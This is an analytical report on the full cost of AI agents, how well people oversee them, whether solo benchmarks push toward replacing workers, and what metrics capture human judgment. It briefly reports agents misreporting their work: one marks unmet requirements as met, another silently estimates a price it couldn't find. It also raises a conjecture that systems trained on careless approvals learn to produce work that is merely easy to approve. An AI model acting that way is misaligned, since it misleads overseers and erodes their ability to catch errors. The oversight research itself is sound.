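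But the scientists reported a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to experiments and checking. A laboratory that measured its progress by the number of hypotheses it produced would record a large gain, even if it finished no more experiments than before.

Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saved seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. The remaining benefit is still substantial, although people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial showed.

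*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when the request required more expertise. The logs give a rough idea of how often scientists question ChatGPT's answers, but they don't include checking outside the chat, such as reading a cited paper or repeating a calculation, which probably takes longer.

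Better models won't necessarily reduce this work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that they can help with checking but can also produce more material and take researchers into fields they know less well. Checking also takes time when the answer is right. In the $190 example, the company pays for a review of all the reports, including the 70 percent with nothing wrong.

### Costs missing on the human side

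Someone defending the simple comparison could reply that the human figure also leaves out costs. Employers have to recruit, train and manage people, and someone usually reviews their work. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that they counted the cost of reviewing the model's work but not the professional's, and that they ignored the chance that the professional's work was unusable. They also valued the time of experts with an average of 14 years' experience at the median wage for their occupation, which probably understates what those experts would cost.

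The reply is correct, and it can change the result. Suppose the person's report also needs a $40 review and adds $60 in recruiting, training and management costs. The full cost of the person's report rises from $260 to $360, while the agent's rises only from $190 to $210, because people redo only a fifth of its reports. The person's report now costs about 1.7 times as much as the agent's, up from 1.4 times.

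But agents need managing too. If someone spends half an hour choosing what to delegate, writing the instructions and gathering the files, the agent's cost rises from $210 to $250, and its advantage falls back to about 1.4. Some of the $60 may also be a fixed cost, like the machine shop's rent, that the company would still pay after delegating the report.

Which omission matters more depends on the work. For a routine report that a reviewer can check in five minutes, leaving out the cost of hiring and managing people could easily make the agent look worse than it is. For a change to a payment system, leaving out the cost of missed defects is probably the bigger error, because a single one might cost more than a year of computing.

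## What happens to human oversight when it is not measured?

The full cost of using an agent depends heavily on how many of its mistakes the reviewer misses, and few companies know that number. Reviewers and approvals are much easier to count, but a reviewer can lose the practice, attention or background knowledge needed to spot a mistake while the number of approvals stays the same.

Studies from 2026 found that people overseeing agents often missed mistakes while feeling sure of their work. There is less evidence that this work reduces their skill over months or years. More human review doesn't always help, since a reviewer who is less expert than the machine can make its results worse.

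### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what automation leaves for people to do in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who distrust the operator automate everything they can. The operator still has to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires several things that operators get mainly from running the process themselves:

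- Manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may be a beginner again by the time of an emergency.
- Knowledge of how the plant behaves. People develop this by trying things and seeing what happens, and they forget what they rarely use.
- A sense of what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that.

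Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. To keep operators alert, some plants made them write down the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

These problems get worse as the machine improves. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of an agent's reports a week. If 30 percent are bad, the reviewer gets plenty of practice. If one in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer sees one about every ten weeks. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training their operators. She also worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Programmers who learned to code before agents existed may now be in the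 same position as the operators who learned by hand.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of process control and didn't measure how quickly skills fade. Some of her points also apply better to a power plant than to an office. A person reviewing an agent's code usually has hours rather than seconds to respond, so quick reactions matter much less than knowing how the program works. One of her remedies was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers stopped them, which must have kept them in practice.

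### Confident programmers who missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of the 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves intermediate in Python, used an agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a "silent" defect that broke a less obvious requirement without failing the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

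In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. Most of the others did some checking too:

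| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Obtained a pass from the supplied checks | 71 |
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The most common failure was doing some checking but not testing the right thing. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognize it.

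Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had left a defect in place, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they did so. Even the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57 percent of their silent defects, compared with 17 percent for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

An activity log could be misleading. When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62 percent of the task not typing, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. They were presumably reading or thinking, but a manager who judged reviewers by their keystrokes would have rated the better work lower. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they recognized the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so these times don't show that slower reviewing would have caught more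 defects.

These miss rates could change a decision about whether to use an agent. In the earlier example of an agent that writes reports, the reviewer missed a third of the bad ones, and the full cost was $190 per report, against $260 for a person. If the reviewer missed 61 percent, as participants did here, the agent's full cost would rise to about $252, nearly as much as a person's, but the company's bills for computing and review would not change.

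But 61 percent isn't a general miss rate. The researchers chose defects that the checks wouldn't reveal, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort.

Participants also improved. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs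 a larger test.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

A laboratory task can't show how people supervise agents in their own jobs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the result afterward, and they used several shortcuts:

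- They read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

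Reviewers who take the shortcut of trusting the tests would miss the silent defects described in *Looks Fine to Me*. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably riskier, because reviewers are least able to spot mistakes there. But Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Developers also put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

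In the interviews, developers also described oversight that would not appear in a record of reviews. They wrote standing instructions, barred agents from deleting certain files, and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to check. A developer who spends an hour on the plan and five minutes reviewing the result may oversee the agent better than one who does the reverse.

The study relied on 17 volunteers describing their own habits, so it can show that these shortcuts exist but not how common they are or how many mistakes get through. The agents were from mid-2025, and the developers gave them fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would make watching the agents more useful but more tiring.

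### A better display that didn't catch more errors

If people miss mistakes because an agent's records are too long to read, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

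In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of the participants noticed.

The researchers then compared several ways of summarizing what the agent had done. For the last study, they built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and marked whether the agent had met each requirement. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

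| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed, because the display showed a requirement as met whenever the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

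The samples were tiny, and the confidence intervals are consistent with either a real improvement in accuracy or none. Saving 40 seconds on each error would still be useful. But a company that judged the new display by reviewers' speed and confidence would call it a clear success, even though the reviewers caught no more errors.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that:

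1. agents produce more than anyone can properly read, and keep asking for permission to continue;
2. people get used to approving and stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue;
3. as people do less of the underlying work, they lose the skills they need to judge it;
4. if developers train new systems on these careless approvals, the systems will learn to produce work that is easy to approve, and oversight will get weaker still.

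Approval fatigue could develop when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one of its 2,000 requests in a month of 20 working days is dangerous. Someone who approves everything without reading it will make the right decision 99.95 percent of the time. The habit saves a lot of effort and will seem to work well until the dangerous request arrives.

This position paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. The evidence is best for the first two steps, although Mitchell and colleagues give no figures on how quickly approval fatigue sets in. Interviews with developers also support these steps, but Passi was an author of both the interview study and this paper. The evidence for the loss of skill comes largely from users' self-reports and from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot.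 Researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly over months to show that overseeing agents causes the loss. The last step, which the paper calls a "potential" feedback loop, is conjecture.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users have to authorize an agent's actions, rather than just evaluate the pages a search engine returns, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The improvement in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can learn quite quickly if someone shows them what they missed, but many reviewers probably never find out what they missed.

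Mitchell and colleagues recommend, among other things, that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's and regularly do the underlying work without AI. The second resembles the hands-on period that Bainbridge suggested for each shift. Both practices take time, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance on AI.

### Presence, action and the ability to catch a fault

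A record of oversight might show any of these:

- Presence: someone had the job of overseeing the work.
- Action: that person did something, such as opening a file, running a test or approving the result.
- Ability: that person had the knowledge, time, information and authority to find the fault and stop it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, someone was present for all 71 silent defects and took extra action in 65 cases, but fixed only 28 of the defects. A company that recorded only presence and action would have seen almost perfect oversight. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial were also present, and their signatures showed that they had acted.

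Companies usually record whether a reviewer was present and whether they acted, because software can log both automatically. To measure how well the reviewer can find faults, someone has to know where the faults are, for example by planting them or having a second expert review the same work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, interpret its output, and override or reverse it. But they note that such frameworks contain little about whether a person could realistically do all this at each decision. A company might respond by appointing a trained reviewer, adding an override button and logging approvals. These steps would document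 that a reviewer was present and acted, but not whether the reviewer would notice a bad decision.

Nobody knows whether regulators will accept that kind of evidence, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the act containing Article 14. For high-risk AI built into products, the law firm VdA gives a start date of August 2, 2028.

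### Utah's shrinking review of AI prescriptions

Utah has allowed Nolla Health to test an AI system that writes first-time prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the launch. In it, the state says it does not endorse the technology and preserves patients' right to seek a legal remedy if the technology physically harms them.

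Less review is reasonable if the early results are good, but 500 patients can't show that serious mistakes are very rare. If physicians find no mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If physicians notice only half of the mistakes, it could be as high as about 1.2 percent. The number of patients reviewed doesn't measure how well the physicians reviewed them.

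A weekly sample takes a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose one prescription in 100 is wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, chosen at random. The physician would need about 15 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If the physician recognized only half of the mistakes, it would take about 30 weeks, more than half the length of the pilot. Reviews after the fact also can't keep a bad prescription from reaching the patient.

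Keeping a physician on every case wouldn't necessarily be safer in the long run. A doctor who approves hundreds of correct prescriptions for acne cream may well stop reading them, as we would expect from Bainbridge's account of monitoring. The state could learn more about the system from 20 cases read carefully than from 500 quick approvals. For a low-risk treatment, it may be worth giving up physician review of every case in exchange for careful review of a few.

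Utah uses similar stages for higher-risk drugs. In an earlier pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression. Published accounts differ on how physicians review its renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 percent. Reviewing each class separately is much more informative, since a system could handle blood pressure drugs well and antidepressants badly.

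### When a human reviewer makes the result worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but they didn't usually beat the AI when it was already better than they were. Researchers sometimes misquote this result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, write that the teams did worse than "either alone".

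Two of the experiments show the difference. They used the same design, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time in both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, the human-AI combination outperformed either one alone when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference on average.

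Requiring a person to approve every decision can add mistakes, particularly as AI systems become better than their reviewers. In the hotel task, adding a person raised errors from 270 to 310 per 1,000 reviews. That could still be worthwhile if the person also prevented a few disasters, but average accuracy wouldn't show this because it counts a disaster the same as a trivial mistake. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before people commonly worked with agents, and in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They provide little evidence about people who plan a job with an agent or stop it halfway through.

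A more recent study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), did test people supervising agents. The agents used websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes already ticked to share personal data. They often fell for these tricks because they prioritized finishing the task. Human supervision helped them avoid more of the tricks, but it also narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load.

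Feedback may matter more than the amount of review. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 106 experiments, found that most of the studies had overlooked ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns. Still, reviewers can't learn from a defect they missed if the company never traces it back to their approval.

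## Do benchmarks that pit AI against people steer development toward replacement?

An agent that helped its reviewer notice a mistake would get no credit for it on most benchmarks, because no reviewer takes part in the test. Some researchers think this affects what companies build as well as how people judge it. They argue that:

1. benchmarks mostly test AI systems working alone, often against a human score;
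2. developers work to raise their benchmark scores;
3. so their products replace people in work where they could have assisted them.

Benchmarks seem to focus research on whatever they measure. There is little evidence that they push companies to replace people, and much of the pressure to do so would exist without them.

### Substitutes, complements and centaurs

Economists call a machine a substitute for labor when it does a task instead of a worker, and a complement when it makes the worker's effort more valuable. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that comparing AI working alone with humans working alone steers developers toward substitutes. They rely on economic models in which automation displaces workers, while new tasks that people do better raise demand for workers. They also think these tests leave out abilities that a good colleague needs, such as asking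 clarifying questions and admitting uncertainty.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The economic case comes from *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), which argues that workers lose bargaining power when machines copy what they can already do, whereas machines that help people do new things can create far more value. Brynjolfsson thought technologists, business executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to automate, so benchmarks would be only part of the problem.

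The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes a team's performance as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the AI's computing budget and L is the number of minutes a person spends. An evaluator can then work out how much one more minute of human time adds.

Suppose each point of quality on a job is worth $5 to an employer, who pays a worker $40 an hour. Ignoring the cost of computing, two models might compare like this:

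| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 80 | 70 |
| Score with an hour of the worker's time | 82 | 90 |
| Value of the worker's hour | $10 | $100 |
| Employer's best result after wages | $400, without the worker | $410, with the worker |

Model A beats Model B on a solo benchmark. An employer who chooses Model A for that reason will find that an hour of the worker's time costs more than it adds, and will stop paying for it. With Model B, the employer would have been $10 better off and the worker would still have the job. Andreas Haupt thinks developers make the same mistake when they decide what to improve, and that as a result "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily".

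### Do developers build for the test?

Most well-known benchmarks test AI alone, but there are exceptions. On the LMArena leaderboard, people ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon are also in effect tests of a person and an AI together.

Benchmarks have sped up research in the past. In the 1980s the American defense research agency DARPA paid for a standard evaluation of speech recognition. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) recount in *More than Marketing?* that researchers could then measure their progress more often and improve their systems faster. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, to support their statement that benchmarks steer progress. Neither example shows what would have happened if the test had scored people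 and machines together.

Hardy and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, policy or product development. Scores mattered a great deal in research. One participant said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark "won't get published", and another called a very bad score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. People working on products used falling scores to find mistakes, but they rarely decided whether to launch based on a high score, and one software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

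Several of these participants found that public benchmarks didn't match what their customers needed, so they built their own tests or checked the output by hand. A firm that buys AI this way is much freer than the machine shops whose defense contracts required them to use the programming language APT. The interviews took place in September 2024 with a small group of volunteers in the United States, so they can't show how the leading laboratories choose what to build.

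Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, in another position paper, worry that when one rule for selecting research dominates, ideas that don't fit it can't survive. That seems plausible for academic papers that have to beat a benchmark, but companies have many benchmarks to choose from. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63 percent were used by only one developer and 39 percent appeared with only one model. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

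A company with this much choice can pick tests that suit a product it has already decided to build. During 2025, announcements increasingly highlighted tests of agents' abilities, such as planning and using tools, and fewer highlighted tests of mathematics and coding. The new tests may have encouraged companies to build agents, or companies may have decided to sell agents and then looked for suitable tests. Baack and colleagues studied public announcements, which can't show which came first.

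They do show that developers can use a benchmark for a purpose quite different from its designers'. GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark in their collection, consists of very hard science questions. Its designers wanted to help researchers develop ways of supervising AI when even experts struggle to check the answers. Companies now cite high scores on it as evidence that their models are capable. They can therefore use a benchmark designed to improve human oversight to suggest that a model needs little of it, and the same could happen to a team benchmark.

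### What a model of incentives can and can't show

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat a benchmark as an incentive contract. The designer gives each test item a weight, and a laboratory decides how much effort to put into each kind of training. In the simplest case, where each kind of training improves one skill,

effort = weight × improvement per unit of effort ÷ cost

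with a cost that rises faster and faster as the laboratory does more. If a benchmark gives no weight to asking good questions, the laboratory puts no effort into teaching a model to ask them. The skill may still improve if training for solo work happens to improve it too.

This model shows how benchmarks could steer development toward replacement, but it isn't evidence that they do, because it assumes that the laboratory responds to the score. A real laboratory also hears from paying customers, who may complain if an AI system never asks what they meant.

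Haupt and colleagues also compared a standard collection of test questions with a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted to stay involved. The questions rarely matched the kinds of work that workers wanted improved, and mathematics questions matched especially poorly. But workers wanted AI to take over some tasks, often tedious ones, so a benchmark that encourages replacement at a task doesn't necessarily go against their wishes.

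### Does the best solo model make the best assistant?

Research is mixed on whether training a model for solo work improves its ability to help people just as much. If it does, it hardly matters which of the two a benchmark measures.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven realistic work tasks. Each model either did the task itself or wrote guidance for a weaker "worker" model, which then did it. A panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing which model was responsible. The models' rankings in the two roles were only modestly correlated, and the model that was best at doing the work lost as an assistant on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the worker did better without guidance than with any model's guidance.

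This is the best available evidence that working alone and assisting are different skills, but the worker being assisted was an AI. A person might ignore bad guidance that a weak model would follow, or misread good guidance. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar finding about people. Bansal and colleagues found that the most accurate AI can be a worse teammate because people struggle to predict when it will be wrong.

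*Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, by contrast, provides evidence that general improvements in AI models also help people work. Its experiments randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of computing. The professionals finished their tasks roughly 8 percent faster for each year of model progress, and greater training compute accounted for a little over half of the gain. The experiments didn't include a model trained specifically to assist, which might have saved the professionals more time.

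### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is one of the few regular measures of whether people use AI to help with tasks or to automate them. It classifies conversations with Claude, the company's AI, as "augmented" when the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude, and as "automated" when the user hands the task over.

Automated use overtook augmented use in the September 2025 report. By November, according to Anthropic (2026), augmented use had risen five points to 52 percent and automated use had fallen four points to 45 percent. PPC Land puts the augmented share at 53 percent for February 2026. Agents became much better at working alone over this period, so if solo benchmarks were quickly pushing people toward automation, the augmented share should have fallen.

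Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, by contrast, Anthropic found that automated use was still dominant in November, as one might expect when a program sends the requests. Automated use fell sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced another classifier and reported chat separately from business traffic, which makes long-term comparisons even harder.

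Even a perfectly consistent series would be weak evidence about jobs. If the automated share fell from 49 to 45 percent while the total number of conversations doubled, the number of automated conversations would still rise by 84 percent. A conversation can also count as augmented when one person works with Claude on a task that used to take three people. And the index covers only one company's customers, whose habits partly reflect its product decisions. Anthropic notes that new features, such as file creation and memory, were introduced while augmented use was rising.

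### Why evaluators would keep solo tests

Testing people is expensive. Suppose a model and its user complete 60 percent of a set of tasks, and a developer wants to know whether a new version raises this to 65 percent. The developer would need about 1,500 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each attempt takes a participant two hours at $50 an hour, the attempts would cost $150,000 per version. Giving the same people both versions could reduce the number of attempts needed, but they would need new tasks each time. An agent working alone can make all the attempts overnight, and another laboratory can repeat the test without recruiting anyone.

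Haupt and colleagues' theory gives some support to this defense. For a benchmark with a single item, they find that the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily effort improves the score, s is the noise in the result, and r is how much the laboratory dislikes risk. If w, x and r are all 1, an item with noise of 0.25 should get a weight of 0.8, while one with noise of 1 should get only 0.5. People differ in skill and motivation, so team scores are likely to be noisier. A designer who valued teamwork just as much as solo work could therefore still have reason to give it less weight.

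Safety testers such as METR also need to test agents working alone, because a test of how well an agent cooperates with a helpful user could easily miss what it can do without direction.

Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep solo tests for basic screening, use simulated users to try out ideas cheaply, and save tests with real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show too little of people's fatigue and bias. They mainly object to treating the solo score as the only one worth having. The cost of human studies is a weak reason to rely on that score alone, since a company that spends heavily on training a model could afford a few studies before releasing it.

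### Would companies replace people anyway?

Employers can save on wages by automating, whether or not anyone publishes a benchmark. The engineers Piore interviewed in the 1960s already preferred machines to hourly workers, and overhead rules and taxes made machines look even cheaper.

Coey (2026) explains why the incentive may grow as AI improves. Suppose someone spends half their time programming and half agreeing on plans with colleagues. Halving the planning time raises their output by a third. If AI then reduces the programming time to zero, halving the planning time doubles their output. Whatever people still do becomes the main bottleneck, so companies have more to gain from automating it. Coey expects these bottlenecks to disappear one by one until the "centaur age" ends.

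Automating part of a job can help the worker for a while. If someone splits their time evenly between planning and programming, and AI takes over the programming, they can plan full time and produce twice as much. That should strengthen their bargaining position until a company automates the planning too. How long the advantage lasts depends on how hard the remaining work is to automate, and benchmarks could shorten it if they draw researchers toward that work.

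Centaur evaluations wouldn't necessarily protect the worker either, because they can show an employer where people add nothing as well as where they help. In the example above, once Model A scores more than 82 alone, the employer makes more money by using it without a worker than by using Model B with one, and a good evaluation would show this accurately. In the hotel-review experiment, adding a person already made the AI's results worse.

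### Verifiable tasks and slow organizations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, suggest another way testing and progress may be connected. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

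This fits a narrower version of the steering claim, that developers improve what a computer can grade. The narrower claim has better support than the claim about replacement, because developers can use an automatic grader directly in training as well as for publicity. But it doesn't imply that products will replace people rather than assist them. A model that is very good at passing software tests could do a programmer's job or save the programmer an afternoon of work. The gap may also narrow, since METR found newer models improving at some tasks that call for judgment.

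Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. A hospital that buys a capable agent still has to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. If they are right, the organizations that adopt AI will often decide whether it replaces or assists people, long after a laboratory has published its benchmark scores.

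They don't think organizations should keep every existing job or procedure for its own sake. When clinical trials hold up a new drug, for example, they want researchers to ask whether the trials could be faster. Like Coey, they expect people to remove some bottlenecks, but they give institutions a much larger role in deciding which ones and how quickly. A laboratory that switched to team benchmarks would still be selling to employers with their own reasons for wanting fewer workers or keeping the ones they have.

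## How can metrics register human judgment without distorting it?

An employer who is thinking of replacing a reviewer needs to know what the reviewer contributes, and can't work that out from an agent's pass rate. Seven measures would supply much of what is missing:

- human minutes per accepted task
- interventions sorted by reason
- the share of planted defects that reviewers catch
- defects that escape and turn up later
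- reviewers' confidence compared with their accuracy
- the team's result compared with each partner's alone
- the skill people keep when the AI is gone

None of these metrics is safe to use alone, and some improve when the work gets worse. They also require someone to record how people work, which can easily turn into surveillance. They are probably most useful when a company collects them in small samples and does not base pay on them.

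### Two agents and a hundred tasks

Suppose a company gives the same 100 tasks to two agents. Agent A does 80 correctly. A reviewer spends 40 minutes on each task and catches half of the 20 failures. Agent B does 72 correctly, but its work is easier to check, perhaps because it lists its assumptions. The reviewer spends 15 minutes on each task and catches 90 percent of the 28 failures. A person then needs three hours to redo each failed task the reviewer caught.

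| Per 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done correctly by the agent | 80 | 72 | A |
| Hours of review | 66.7 | 25.0 | B |
| Hours of redoing caught failures | 30.0 | 75.6 | A |
| Total human hours | 96.7 | 100.6 | A |
| Escaped defects | 10 | 2.8 | B |
| Human minutes per accepted task | 58.0 | 60.4 | A |
| Human minutes per sound task | 64.4 | 62.1 | B |

Agent A wins on an ordinary benchmark and saves about four hours of human time, but it leaves the company with 10 faulty results instead of about three. The last two rows differ only in whether the faulty results count as finished work, and that reverses the ranking.

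With Agent B, people work 3.9 more hours and 7.2 fewer defects escape. Agent B is therefore the better choice if preventing an escaped defect is worth more than about 33 minutes of someone's time. Catching a wrong figure in a customer's invoice is almost certainly worth more than that, but catching a clumsy sentence in an internal memo might not be.

Human time can also fall because reviewers miss defects. If Agent A's reviewer still spent 40 minutes on each task but caught nothing, the total would drop from 96.7 hours to 66.7, and 20 defects would escape. A reviewer who caught every failure would raise the total to 126.7 hours. A company that looked only at hours would rate the reviewer who caught nothing as the most efficient of the three. The full-cost formula corrects this by including escaped defects, but the company first has to find out how many there are.

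### Counting the minutes

A company calculates human minutes per accepted task by adding up the time people spend on instructions, supervision, review and rework, then dividing by the number of tasks they accept. The total has to include time spent on tasks that people abandoned, or the agent will look more efficient than it is.

Software can estimate some of this time. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) measures the gap between an agent's last action before a user's message and its first action afterward, which includes reading the output, writing the next request, and any breaks. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, removes any period of more than two minutes when neither the user nor the agent is active. This excludes breaks, but also the time a reviewer spends reading code for ten minutes without touching the keyboard. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues,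 the programmers who fixed hidden defects spent more of their time not typing, so this rule could discard the most valuable time. A company could check its logs by asking a few people to keep a diary for a day.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much judgment a reviewer exercised. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that accepted code changes from OpenAI's Codex closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for people's changes and 17.2 hours for GitHub Copilot's. These times run from submission to closing, so a change that waited all day for a two-minute review counts as a long review.

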